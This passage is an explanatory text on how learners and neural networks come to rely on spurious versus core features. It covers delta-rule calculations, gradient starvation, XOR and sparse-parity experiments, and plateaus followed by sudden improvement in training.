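The weights approach 0.25 and 0.75, the two features' shares of the combined learning rate. Any two weights that add up to 1 would leave no error. The learning rates determine which pair the learner reaches, because the weights grow in the ratio 1 to 3 from the first passage and stop growing when the error is gone. If each feature had its own error, as in the older theories, both weights would rise to 1.

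On English code, the trained unit gives $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, so it follows the language, but at half the strength of its output on a training passage. In the hypothesis account, when the spurious feature was three times as noticeable as the core feature, three quarters of learners used only the spurious feature and the rest used only the core feature. Their average answer on English code is also $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. The group average on a conflict test therefore cannot distinguish learners who each use one feature from learners who all use both, but individual results can.

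The two accounts also predict the same speedup from a second cue. The delta rule removes 10% of the error per trial with the core feature alone, 30% with the spurious feature alone and 40% with both. The all-or-none model also adds the learning rates, so Trabasso and Bower's finding that the rates add in people was not evidence against gradual learning.

Starting weights also affect the result, because they change how much error is left to divide between the features. If the spurious weight starts at 0.8 from earlier training and the core weight starts at zero, only 0.2 of the error is left, and the core weight ends at 0.05. Small random starting weights have much less effect. If both weights start between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the core weight ends between 0.15 and 0.35, and the model still follows the spurious feature on a conflict test in every run.

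Later theories let learning rates change with experience. In their paper on *PALMS*, software for simulating such theories, Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) describe two ideas about attention that make opposite predictions but both have experimental support. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals attend more to whichever cue best predicts the outcome. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that they attend more to cues whose consequences are uncertain. On Mackintosh's view, a gradual learner would learn faster about whichever feature predicted best early on, and so could end up relying mostly on that feature, much as a hypothesis tester does. Relying mostly on one feature is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a learner tested whole rules.

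### A spurious cue that sometimes fails

Now let the core feature match the feedback on every trial and the spurious feature on 80% of trials, with the same learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3. The spurious feature's correlation with the feedback is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and so is its correlation with the core feature. Averaged over the possible trials, the changes in the weights are

$$\Delta w_c = 0.1\,(1 - w_c - 0.6\,w_s), \qquad \Delta w_s = 0.3\,(0.6 - 0.6\,w_c - w_s)$$

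At the start both weights are zero, so the spurious weight grows by 0.18 and the core weight by only 0.1. Repeating the calculation gives the average weights over many learners who see different random sequences:

| Trials completed | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

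Going by these averages, when the features conflict, the unit follows the spurious one for the first six trials and the core one from the seventh. The spurious weight then decays to zero. As the core weight grows, the error shrinks on trials where the features agree, which are the only trials that strengthen the spurious feature. Trials where they disagree still produce a large error, which lowers the spurious weight and raises the core weight.

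The spurious weight decays slowly when counterexamples are rare. If both features have a learning rate of 0.1, the weight late in training halves about every 17 trials when the spurious feature fails 20% of the time, every 69 trials when it fails 5% of the time, and every 346 when it fails 1% of the time. If a developer stopped training early, the network would still rely on the spurious feature.

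The hypothesis account makes the same broad prediction here. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence, however, the network kept the spurious feature, which fits neither account in its simplest form. Their network was nonlinear, and the delta rule guarantees that the weight returns to zero only for a linear unit.

### Noisy feedback

In the two-feature environment from earlier, the core feature matches the feedback on 90% of trials and the spurious feature on 80%. Their correlations with the feedback are $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Because the features are independent given the feedback, their correlation with each other is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

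The weights stop changing on average when the error no longer correlates with either feature. This condition gives two equations, known as the normal equations:

$$w_c + 0.48\,w_s = 0.8$$
$$0.48\,w_c + w_s = 0.6$$

Substituting $w_s = 0.6 - 0.48\,w_c$ into the top equation gives

$$w_c = \frac{0.8 - 0.48 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.48^2} = \frac{0.512}{0.7696} \approx 0.67, \qquad w_s = \frac{0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.48^2} = \frac{0.216}{0.7696} \approx 0.28$$

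These are the weights that ordinary linear regression would find. Reed and Marks (1999) describe the delta rule in *Neural Smithing* as basically linear regression carried out step by step. With a learning rate of 0.01 for both features, the average spurious weight overshoots to about 0.32 around trial 200, then settles at 0.28. Individual learners' weights continue to fluctuate around these values because noisy feedback keeps producing errors.

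Unequal learning rates would change the path the weights take but not, on average, where they end, because the normal equations have only one solution. However, when the two features always agree, the final weights do depend on the learning rates. A spurious feature that is easy to notice therefore has a lasting advantage only if the feedback never distinguishes it from the core feature, or if training stops early.

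More training does not remove the remaining reliance on the spurious feature. The unit's output is 0.95 when the features agree and 0.38 in the core feature's direction when they conflict. If we treat these outputs as average answers between $-1$ and $+1$, they correspond to confidences of 97% and 69%, exactly what Bayes' rule gives.

Write $r_c$ and $r_s$ for the two features' correlations with the feedback. In any environment of this form, the spurious weight settles at

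$$w_s = \frac{r_s\,(1 - r_c^2)}{1 - r_c^2 r_s^2}$$

The spurious weight is zero only if the spurious feature is uninformative or the core feature is perfectly correlated with the feedback. If the core feature matched the feedback on 99% of trials instead of 90%, the spurious weight would fall from 0.28 to about 0.04. Less noisy feedback therefore reduces reliance on the spurious feature, even if the spurious correlation stays the same.

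The core weight of 0.67 is close to the two thirds of trials on which the all-or-none learner uses the core rule, but this is a coincidence. The weight is how much the core cue contributes to every answer.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Spence pointed out that reversing the correct answers before the learner's accuracy has risen above chance should separate the accounts. The reversal should slow a gradual learner, which has to unlearn the weights it has built up, but not a learner that has so far tested only other rules. Suppose a cue has a learning rate of 0.05. After ten trials its weight is 0.40, which may be too little to outweigh a strong position habit. If the trainer then reverses the answers, the learner needs about seven more trials to bring the weight back to zero. Spence also insisted that the prediction depends on the learner having perceived the cue, because a cue the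 animal never looked at has no strength to lose. This qualification is reasonable, but it lets defenders of the theory explain away a negative result.

The response to a single counterexample distinguishes the two accounts only if the learning rate is small. The unit trained on Spanish code and English prose has weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If it is then shown one passage of English code labelled X, its output is $-0.5$ and the feedback is $+1$, so the error is 1.5. With the learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the weights become 0.40 and 0.30, and this one example makes the unit follow the core feature, which would look just like dropping a hypothesis. With rates a hundred times smaller, the weights become 0.2515 and 0.7455, and the unit's answers stay the same.

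The table compares the strict hypothesis account with the delta rule for a linear unit. The right-hand column marks where they make the same prediction.

| | Hypothesis account | Associative account | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presolution accuracy | Flat until the learner finds the right rule, then a jump | Cue strengths grow from the first trial, but accuracy can stay flat and then jump if another cue controls the choice | Yes, if another cue dominates at first |
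| Reversal before solution | Does not slow later learning | Slows later learning, if the learner perceived the cue | No |
| Redundant cues | Each learner uses one cue; learning rates add | Each learner divides the weight between the cues; learning rates add | Only the speed of learning and the group average |
| One counterexample | The learner drops the whole rule and draws again | Both weights move by a step proportional to the error | No, unless the learning rate is large |
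| Differences between runs | With redundant cues, some learners use only the core feature and others only the spurious one | With redundant cues and small starting weights, all runs end near the same division | Only if the core feature is always right and the spurious one sometimes fails: all runs then end with the core feature |
| Knowledge of the unused feature | None | Any feature that correlates with the feedback gains weight early on, even if it does not yet decide the answer | No |

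## How features compete inside a nonlinear network

The delta rule treats features as inputs that already exist and only need weights, but a network usually has to build its features first. Suppose an input contains three bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. Neither of these bits correlates with the label alone, so under the delta rule their weights average zero, however long training lasts. If the third bit is a spurious feature that matches the label on 95% of examples, its weight settles at 0.9 and the unit gets every counterexample wrong. To do better, the learner needs a new feature that responds to the first two bits together.

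In a network with a hidden layer, each hidden neuron computes a candidate feature, and an output weight sets how much that neuron affects the answer. In the simplest case, a single neuron has hidden weight $w$ and output weight $a$, so the output for input $x$ is $awx$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so two small weights grow slowly at first, then faster as each one speeds up the other.

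This compounding magnifies small differences. Suppose the weights behind two features both start at 0.01, and one set grows by 10% per step while the other grows by 5%. After about 48 steps, the first set reaches 1 and the second only about 0.1. Under the delta rule, a feature that gains twice as much per step would be only twice as strong.

### How one feature starves another

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the network's output multiplied by the correct label, so that it is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The loss on one example and the resulting push on a weight $w_i$ are

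$$\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-\gamma}), \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}\; y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where $f$ is the output and $y$ the label. The fraction $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$ is the error signal, and every weight in the network shares it. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.047 when the margin is 3 and 0.007 when the margin is 5. If a spurious feature has already produced a margin of 5 on an example, the core feature learns from that example about 75 times more slowly than it would have at the start. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, explains it with a network that learns to recognise cows from the grass behind them: "If grass is always present, why pay attention to the cow?" He credits the general point to Pezeshki and colleagues (2021).

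Gradient starvation is a form of blocking, since in both cases one feature removes the error that would have driven learning about another. The delta rule only divides credit between existing features, but in a network the lack of error can also stop the second feature from forming.

Counterexamples keep some of the error signal alive. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples on which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, and suppose the network so far uses only that feature, with margin $s$ when it is right and $-s$ when it is wrong. The spurious feature stops growing when the pushes from the two groups cancel:

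$$(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{1+e^{s}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

For the core feature, the two groups push in the same direction, so their contributions sum to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. With 5% counterexamples the sum is 0.095, down from 0.5 at the start of training, and half of it comes from the 5% of examples that the network gets wrong. With no counterexamples, the error signal for the core feature keeps shrinking towards zero.

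Starvation depends on the spurious feature getting ahead, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a simple condition for this. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ the share of examples on which they agree. The spurious feature dominates early training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the spurious feature's correlation with the label. The spurious feature has to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature if the two agree on 95% of examples, 1.67 times as strong if they agree on 80%, and five times as strong if they agree on 60%. The delta rule's first step has the same form, with learning rates in place of strengths.

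The proof covers only a linearised network. It shows that the expected margin is positive on the majority group and negative on the minority group for some period after training begins, but it doesn't establish how long that period lasts. The paper also leaves "strength" undefined, so nobody can use the condition to predict the outcome on a real dataset. The paper shows the expected order on Waterbirds, a collection of bird images in which the background usually matches the type of bird. For landbirds on land, a standard image network's response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

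### A one-bit shortcut against a two-bit rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow this competition in a network that has to build its core feature. The input is a string of $d$ bits. The first two determine the label by the XOR rule, the third is a spurious feature that fails on a share $\lambda$ of examples, and the rest are random. The labels contain no errors. The network has $p$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

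The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Both layers train together on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the network cannot succeed by memorising examples.

Four hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, because a pair of ReLUs with opposite weights gives an absolute value:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - x_2| - |x_1 + x_2|\big)$$

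This is $+1$ when the first two bits differ and $-1$ when they match. A network this small could therefore represent the intended rule.

Training begins with a very short period of *sign alignment*, in which each neuron's weight on the spurious bit, $w_3$, comes to match the sign of its output weight, $a$. Both weights start out random, and $w_3$ starts small. A neuron with positive $a$ raises the output when it fires, so gradient descent pushes its $w_3$ up, which makes it fire more when the spurious bit is $+1$. If $a$ is negative, gradient descent pushes $w_3$ down. In about half the neurons, $w_3$ and $a$ start with opposite signs, but $w_3$ soon crosses zero because it is only a small part of the neuron's starting weights, while the push on it is proportional to $a$, which starts out as large as all of the neuron's input weights combined.

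The spurious feature then grows exponentially. Let $\theta$ be the starting length of each neuron's weight vector and $\eta$ the learning rate. Up to constant factors, one step changes the size of $w_3$ by

$$\eta\,(|w_3| + \theta)$$

The part of the neuron that points towards the XOR solution, $w_{\text{sig}}$, grows by at most about

$$\eta\,\big(\|w_{\text{sig}}\| + \theta/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

if we ignore logarithmic factors. Both formulas describe exponential growth. The difference is in the second term, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger for the spurious feature, or 100 times larger for strings of 10,000 bits. At this stage the spurious feature does not hold back the core feature. It just has a much bigger head start.

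A network is slow to start learning XOR because examples with the same label can push a neuron in opposite directions. For a neuron that responds to $x_1 - x_2$, the two kinds of example labelled $+1$ give this difference opposite values, so their effects cancel out unless the neuron fires for one and not the other. That only happens when the rest of the input contributes little enough for the first two bits to decide whether the neuron fires. This is rare at the start because the random bits together have far more influence than the first two.

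By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the spurious bit on almost every input. The margin is about the average of $w_3^2$ on the majority group and about minus that average on the minority group. Starvation begins at this point, with most of the training still to come. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the margin, the bound on the core feature's growth now contains the factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so the bound falls exponentially as the spurious feature gets stronger. A large $w_3$ also makes the spurious bit determine when the neuron fires, which leaves fewer inputs on which the first two bits can make a difference. The delta rule has no counterpart to this second effect.

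The main theorem gives the exact form of the outcome described earlier, near-perfect accuracy on the majority group and almost none on the minority group. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, and the learning rate, width, starting weights and batch size stay within certain ranges, then after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

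with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for some positive constant $C$. Earlier work by Margalit Glasgow showed that about the same number of steps is enough to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature.

The assumption that the minority share tends to zero is strong. The proof needs it because the spurious feature must keep growing until $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ reaches about $1/\log d$, but it stops growing once $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ has fallen to about $\lambda$. The theorem also describes the network at only one point in training, so it does not rule out that the network would learn XOR later. Because the theorem concerns a limit, it does not give a cutoff for strings of any particular length.

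These results are hard to reconcile with the strict hypothesis account. In one simulation the spurious bit failed on 10% of examples, so the network saw about 500 counterexamples per step. A learner that dropped its rule after an error would have dropped this one immediately, but the network kept strengthening it. The theorem also predicts the same outcome for nearly every set of random starting weights. A hypothesis tester would be this consistent only if it almost never drew the core rule, and even then it would keep the core rule permanently once it found it.

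However, one result looks like what the hypothesis account predicts. The network's answers follow a single feature, and the part of each neuron that could compute XOR has barely grown. A probe might therefore find little more about the core feature than it would in random neurons. The earlier claim that a gradual learner gives some early weight to any feature that correlates with the feedback holds for features available as inputs, but not necessarily for features the network has to build. A probe's failure to find an unused feature is therefore only weak evidence that the network was testing hypotheses.

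### When counterexamples stay common

LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with a constant minority share, 100-bit strings and ten hidden neurons. When that share was large enough, the spurious weights grew geometrically, overshot and began to shrink. Several neurons began to learn the XOR signal around step 500. In further simulations with 50 neurons and a large minority share, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

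Their explanation comes from an idealised model of one neuron. The spurious feature first settles at the margin $\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, the balance point calculated above. The core feature then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*$$

and catches up after about $\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)/(\eta R)$ steps, where $w_0$ is its size at the beginning of this phase. The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the error signal that starvation leaves for the core feature. The table uses their learning rate of 0.05 and assumes $w_0 = 0.001$.

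| Minority share | Error signal for the core feature, relative to the start of training | Steps until the core feature catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 340 |
| 10% | 36% | 370 |
| 5% | 19% | 530 |
| 1% | 4% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 11,400 |

The step counts are rough because the model leaves out interactions between neurons, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved the result for a full network, so the trend is more informative. Reducing counterexamples from 25% to 10% makes little difference to how long the core feature takes to catch up, but reducing them from 1% to 0.1% makes it take almost seven times longer. In this model, the core feature eventually catches up if there are any counterexamples.

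The loss function helps explain why the simulated networks kept the spurious feature after learning XOR, whereas the delta rule would have removed it. The delta rule minimises squared error, which penalises an output of 2 when the target is 1, so any leftover spurious weight keeps causing errors. The logistic loss does not penalise an output for being too large in the correct direction.

A linear unit with the logistic loss is enough to show this. Suppose it has a core feature that is always right, with weight $c$, and a spurious feature that fails on a share $\lambda$ of examples, with weight $s$. As training continues, $c$ keeps growing slowly. Once it is large, the error signals on the two groups are close to $e^{-(c+s)}$ and $e^{-(c-s)}$, and the pushes on the spurious weight cancel when

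$$(1-\lambda)\,e^{-s} = \lambda\,e^{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With 5% counterexamples, the spurious weight converges to 1.47. The unit's answers still follow the core feature on every conflict trial, and the spurious feature's share of the output keeps falling. With this loss, an associative learner can therefore learn the intended rule and still keep the shortcut, which a strict hypothesis tester would have discarded.

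Spurious features also persist in nonlinear networks. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the neurons divided into two groups, one with large weights on the XOR signal and the other with large weights on the spurious bit. More neurons joined the XOR group when counterexamples were more common. So a network can respond to both features even though most of its neurons each specialise in one. This fits gradual association better than hypothesis testing, because both groups contribute to each answer.

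### Complexity and correlation

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) went beyond XOR and a single bit in *Complexity Matters*, varying both the complexity of the features and how often they agreed. They used two families of rules on strings of bits. In a *parity* task, the label is the product of a fixed set of bits, so knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the label. In a *staircase* task, the label is the sign of the sum $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \cdots$. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, because each term it learns makes the next one easier. The difficulty of parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, while that of a staircase grows only polynomially.

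Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples, and measured how long the networks took to learn the core feature almost perfectly. A correlated spurious feature slowed them, and simpler spurious features generally slowed them more. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed on 99% of examples.

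Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. The spurious feature receives a larger gradient than the core feature only if its correlation with the label is high enough, and spurious neurons are also harder to unlearn when the correlation is high. The first reason resembles the condition $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, which also has a threshold. The steep rise in training time does not favour either account of learning, because a hypothesis tester's training time would also rise steeply. It would keep a spurious rule that fails 1% of the time five times as long as one that fails 5% of the time.

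The order in which the features developed is more informative. In the parity tasks, the core neurons gradually came to respond to the core bits, while the spurious neurons kept responding to the spurious bits. In the staircase tasks, the network learned parts of both features during the same period. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training does not always have a spurious phase followed by a core phase. The associative account predicts this partial progress on two rules at once, which a learner that holds one whole rule at a time could not make.

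This also matters for some methods of removing shortcuts. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the examples the network got wrong, on the assumption that these are mostly minority examples. This works if the network learns the spurious feature first. If it learns both features together, its early mistakes may have little to do with which group an example belongs to, and Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which methods of this kind fail completely. Stopping the initial training too early can cause the same problem because, as LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, the network's mistakes reliably identify the minority group only after the first phase they describe is over.

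Qiu and colleagues also found that the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core feature. The output weights attached to the spurious feature stayed stable too, especially when the correlation was strong. LaBonte and Muthukumar later cited these findings and say that their XOR analysis proves some of them and reproduces others in simulations.

### Noise in the gradient

The calculations so far mostly use average gradients, but real training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the estimate varies randomly from batch to batch. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that this noise helps the core feature.

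One model treats each training example as a player in a game with two strategies. An example can push the network's weights mainly towards the core feature or mainly towards the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls after the update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch at random. The game has two stable outcomes, in which the examples all push towards the core feature or all push towards the shortcut.

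Li and colleagues assume that an example that pushes towards the shortcut gains a little even when the update favours the core feature, whereas an example that pushes towards the core feature loses a little when the update favours the shortcut. This asymmetry makes the shortcut the safer strategy when examples disagree. Their theory predicts that the shortcut strategy takes over in full-batch training, where every update averages over the whole training set. With small batches, examples that push towards the core feature sometimes make up most of a batch by chance and gain from the update, so the theory predicts that the core strategy takes over if the training set is large enough.

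The theory relies heavily on the assumption that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, so it cannot explain how a network builds a difficult feature in the first place. Li and colleagues also state one condition of the full-batch theorem with opposite signs in the main text and in the proof. The algebra supports the version in the proof, which requires that the shortcut subnetwork not be too far ahead of the core one.

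Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The core feature was whether a digit was below five, and colour matched the label on 90% of examples. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the raw images and the digit group for 17%, and the networks learned colour first. The researchers then compared full-batch training with batches of 128. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly, but the gradients of individual examples still clustered mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit after small-batch training.

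Accuracy on new images was only slightly higher with small batches (98.1%) than with full batches (97.1%), and the new images had the same colour correlation as the training set. A better measure is the paper's score for shortcut bias, which compares pairs of examples that share one feature but differ in the other. This score fell as smaller batches added more noise to training, but it rose when Li and colleagues added random noise to the images, even though that noise carried no information about the labels. They suggest that the network memorises the noise in individual images, which lowers the loss without needing the core feature.

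Small batches also mean more updates in each pass through the data, which might help a slow core feature catch up regardless of the noise. The result may not carry over to harder core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks also trained on batches, but the theorem requires batches so large that the updates stay close to the average gradient, so it doesn't show whether smaller batches would have helped the networks learn XOR.

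In this theory, nearly all examples end up pushing towards the same feature, which is closer to the hypothesis-testing account, where a single feature wins. But this happens gradually. At every step, the combined push from all the examples in the batch moves the weights, and the balance between features shifts as some examples switch from one feature to another.

### Taking away the dominant directions

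If starvation keeps a network from learning a complex feature, the network should learn that feature once the simpler one no longer competes with it. Yunis tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. In earlier experiments by Shah and colleagues (2020), a variety of networks used only the digit. This is an extreme case of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simpler features when several would work.

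Yunis used the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component reads one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input, writes to one direction $u_i$ in its output, and has a strength $\sigma_i$. The experiment then went through repeated rounds:

1. Train a four-layer network until it fits the data.
2. Take the three strongest input directions from each weight matrix and add them to a list $V$.
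3. Start again with new random weights, and remove the listed directions from the weights and from every gradient step, so that $\nabla W$ becomes $\nabla W(I - VV^\top)$.

In the first round, swapping the digits while keeping the label made the network wrong almost every time, and swapping the photographs made no difference. The two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Over the next rounds, the networks relied on finer and finer details of the digits. Eventually they relied on the photographs, and swapping a car for a truck then caused errors more than 70% of the time. All of these networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell as they came to depend on the harder feature.

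The experiment shows that this kind of network could have learned from the photographs with the same labels, but didn't because the digits were easier. It does not isolate starvation as the cause. Yunis notes that the later networks had lost most of the useful information about the digits, so the procedure may have worked simply by removing the easy cue. The result fits both accounts, because a hypothesis tester that could no longer use its first rule would also switch to another.

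To check whether the early networks had encoded information about the photographs without using it, Yunis trained probes to tell cars from trucks, using the combined middle layers of five networks at a time. The probes were right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds. Both scores are above the 50% expected from guessing, but Yunis warns that they are probably too high because the probe was almost as powerful as the original network. The uncertainty on the later score, 3.9 percentage points, is also nearly as large as the difference between the two. The results are at best weak evidence that the early networks had encoded this unused information.

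The method did not work on larger image classifiers. Yunis compared groups of networks trained with it to groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Probes on a new task reached 30.4% accuracy with the first kind of group and 29.8% with the second, and the networks were about as similar to one another in both kinds. He suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Two directions in a weight matrix can be perpendicular and still carry the same information, because the next layer can learn to use either one.

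## Sudden improvement and what it shows about learning

In the all-or-none model of human learning, accuracy stays flat until the learner picks the right rule, then jumps. Many networks have training curves of the same shape. The jump shows that a feature with little influence on the network's answers came to control them within a short stretch of training. But the network may already have learned something about that feature, and may not have been following another rule, so the curve alone doesn't show that it searched until it found the answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to look at what changed inside the network during the flat stretch, or at how the length of that stretch varies between runs.

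### Searching for hidden bits

Barak and colleagues chose *sparse parity*, a task that seems solvable only by search. Each input is a string of $n$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner has to work out which $k$ bits determine the label. Suppose there are five bits and the label is the second times the fourth. The string $(+1, -1, +1, -1, -1)$ then has the label $+1$, and changing the fourth bit changes the label to $-1$.

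A learner that guesses "first times fourth" has one bit right, but its guess matches the label on exactly half of all strings. The guess "first times third" has no bits right and also matches on half. Every wrong set of bits gets this same score, so the learner can't tell from the score whether a guess is close. With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. Twenty examples would usually be enough to rule out all but one, but a learner that can only check how well each guess correlates with the label may have to try thousands of sets.

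Neural networks solved the task anyway. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, from single neurons with unusual activation functions to wide two-layer networks, on strings of up to 30 bits, up to four of which were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, each kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, nearly always after the long plateau mentioned earlier.

A plateau followed by sudden improvement has two obvious explanations. One is that noise in training moves the weights at random until they happen to reach a solution, so the plateau is a series of failures. The other is that every step adds a little to the weights on the relevant bits, but accuracy does not improve until those weights exceed the others.

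### What the solving times show

Random search makes a precise prediction about solving times. If every try has the same chance of success, the times follow the geometric distribution, like the errors in the all-or-none model. The search is also *memoryless*, meaning that after 10,000 failures the expected wait is as long as it was at the start. Some runs should therefore be very lucky. The share that finishes within a tenth of the median time is

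$$1 - 0.5^{0.1} \approx 6.7\%$$

or about 67,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found none that solved the task in far fewer steps than the median. This also counts against a more orderly search that works through a list of candidate sets, because about 5% of such runs would finish within a tenth of the median time.

Networks with the same starting weights took about the same time to solve the task even when they trained on different random examples, while networks with different starting weights took very different times. This is further evidence against a search driven by noise in the examples, because such a search should have made solving time depend more on the examples.

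Wider networks were not much faster. If each neuron searched independently, a thousand times as many neurons should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues tried widths from one neuron to three million, with 1,000 runs at each setting, and found that extra width mainly reduced the number of very slow runs.

Networks also learned the relevant bits when 49% of the labels were wrong. The correct rule then matches 51% of the labels, while every other rule matches 50%. A learner that dropped its rule after each error would keep the correct rule for 2.04 trials on average and a wrong one for 2, so it would barely favour the correct rule.

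These results rule out blind search. But no single bit correlates with the label, so it is not obvious what a network could be learning gradually.

### Where the hidden progress comes from

The answer is that a neuron responds to some inputs and not others, and on the inputs it responds to, the relevant bits behave differently from the rest. Take the five-bit example and a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1. The neuron is active when most of the bits are $+1$. Under a simple loss that rewards outputs for agreeing with the label, gradient descent pushes the weight on bit $i$ by

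$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(x_1+\dots+x_5>0)\,\big] = \begin{cases} +3/16 & \text{for the second and fourth bits} \\ -1/16 & \text{for the other three} \end{cases}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. For the second bit, $y x_2$ equals $x_4$, because the second bit multiplied by itself is 1. When most of the bits are $+1$, the fourth bit usually is too, so the average is positive. For the first bit, $y x_1$ is a product of three bits, which has a weaker and negative average on the same inputs. The first gradient step therefore already distinguishes the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones, although the neuron's answers are no better than before.

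The push on a relevant weight depends on a product of $k-1$ bits, while the push on an irrelevant weight depends on a product of $k+1$ bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a *Fourier gap*. The gap shrinks as strings get longer, and distinguishing it from sampling noise takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. Over many small batches, the consistent push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root. If the noise in one step is 100 times larger than the push, the accumulated push matches the accumulated noise after about 10,000 steps.

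The proof for two-layer networks requires specially chosen starting weights and very large batches. In the experiments, networks also succeeded with ordinary starting weights and even with one example per batch, so the theory covers only some of the successful cases.

If a network is making hidden progress, that progress should be measurable. Barak and colleagues define a *progress measure* as any quantity, computed from the current state of training, that helps predict how much longer the network will take. A memoryless search has no such measure. One measure they used, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, grew during the plateau in a way that random drift could not explain. The error started to fall only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

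A plateau and a jump can even come from a smooth equation with no noise in it. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each covering a separate block of the string with one relevant bit. With exact gradients, the irrelevant weights never change. If the relevant weights all start at 1, each grows at the rate $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$. For $k = 3$ the solution is

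$$w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The relevant bit's weight reaches 10 at $t = 0.9$ and grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. If each block has 100 irrelevant bits with weights of 1, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 10, so the relevant bit doesn't match their combined influence until 90% of the time has passed. As the blocks get longer, the network spends almost all of its training time with an error above 49%.

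The plateau depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the task. In very wide networks with a polynomial activation function, large batches made the error fall from the beginning. These networks learned in the same gradual way, but their progress was now visible in the error curve.

### Stages in a deep linear network

A network learning parity has one feature to find. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves a case in which a network learns several things at different times. The network learns the properties of items such as canaries and salmon. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so it can represent only what a single layer could, but it learns differently.

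Suppose there are two items, a canary and a salmon. They share four properties, and each has one of its own: the canary can fly and the salmon can swim. The singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into two *modes*. The strong mode, with strength 3, covers what the two animals have in common. The weak mode, with strength 1, covers the difference between them. Let $a$ be how much of a mode the network has learned and $s$ the mode's full strength. In a deep network that starts with small weights,

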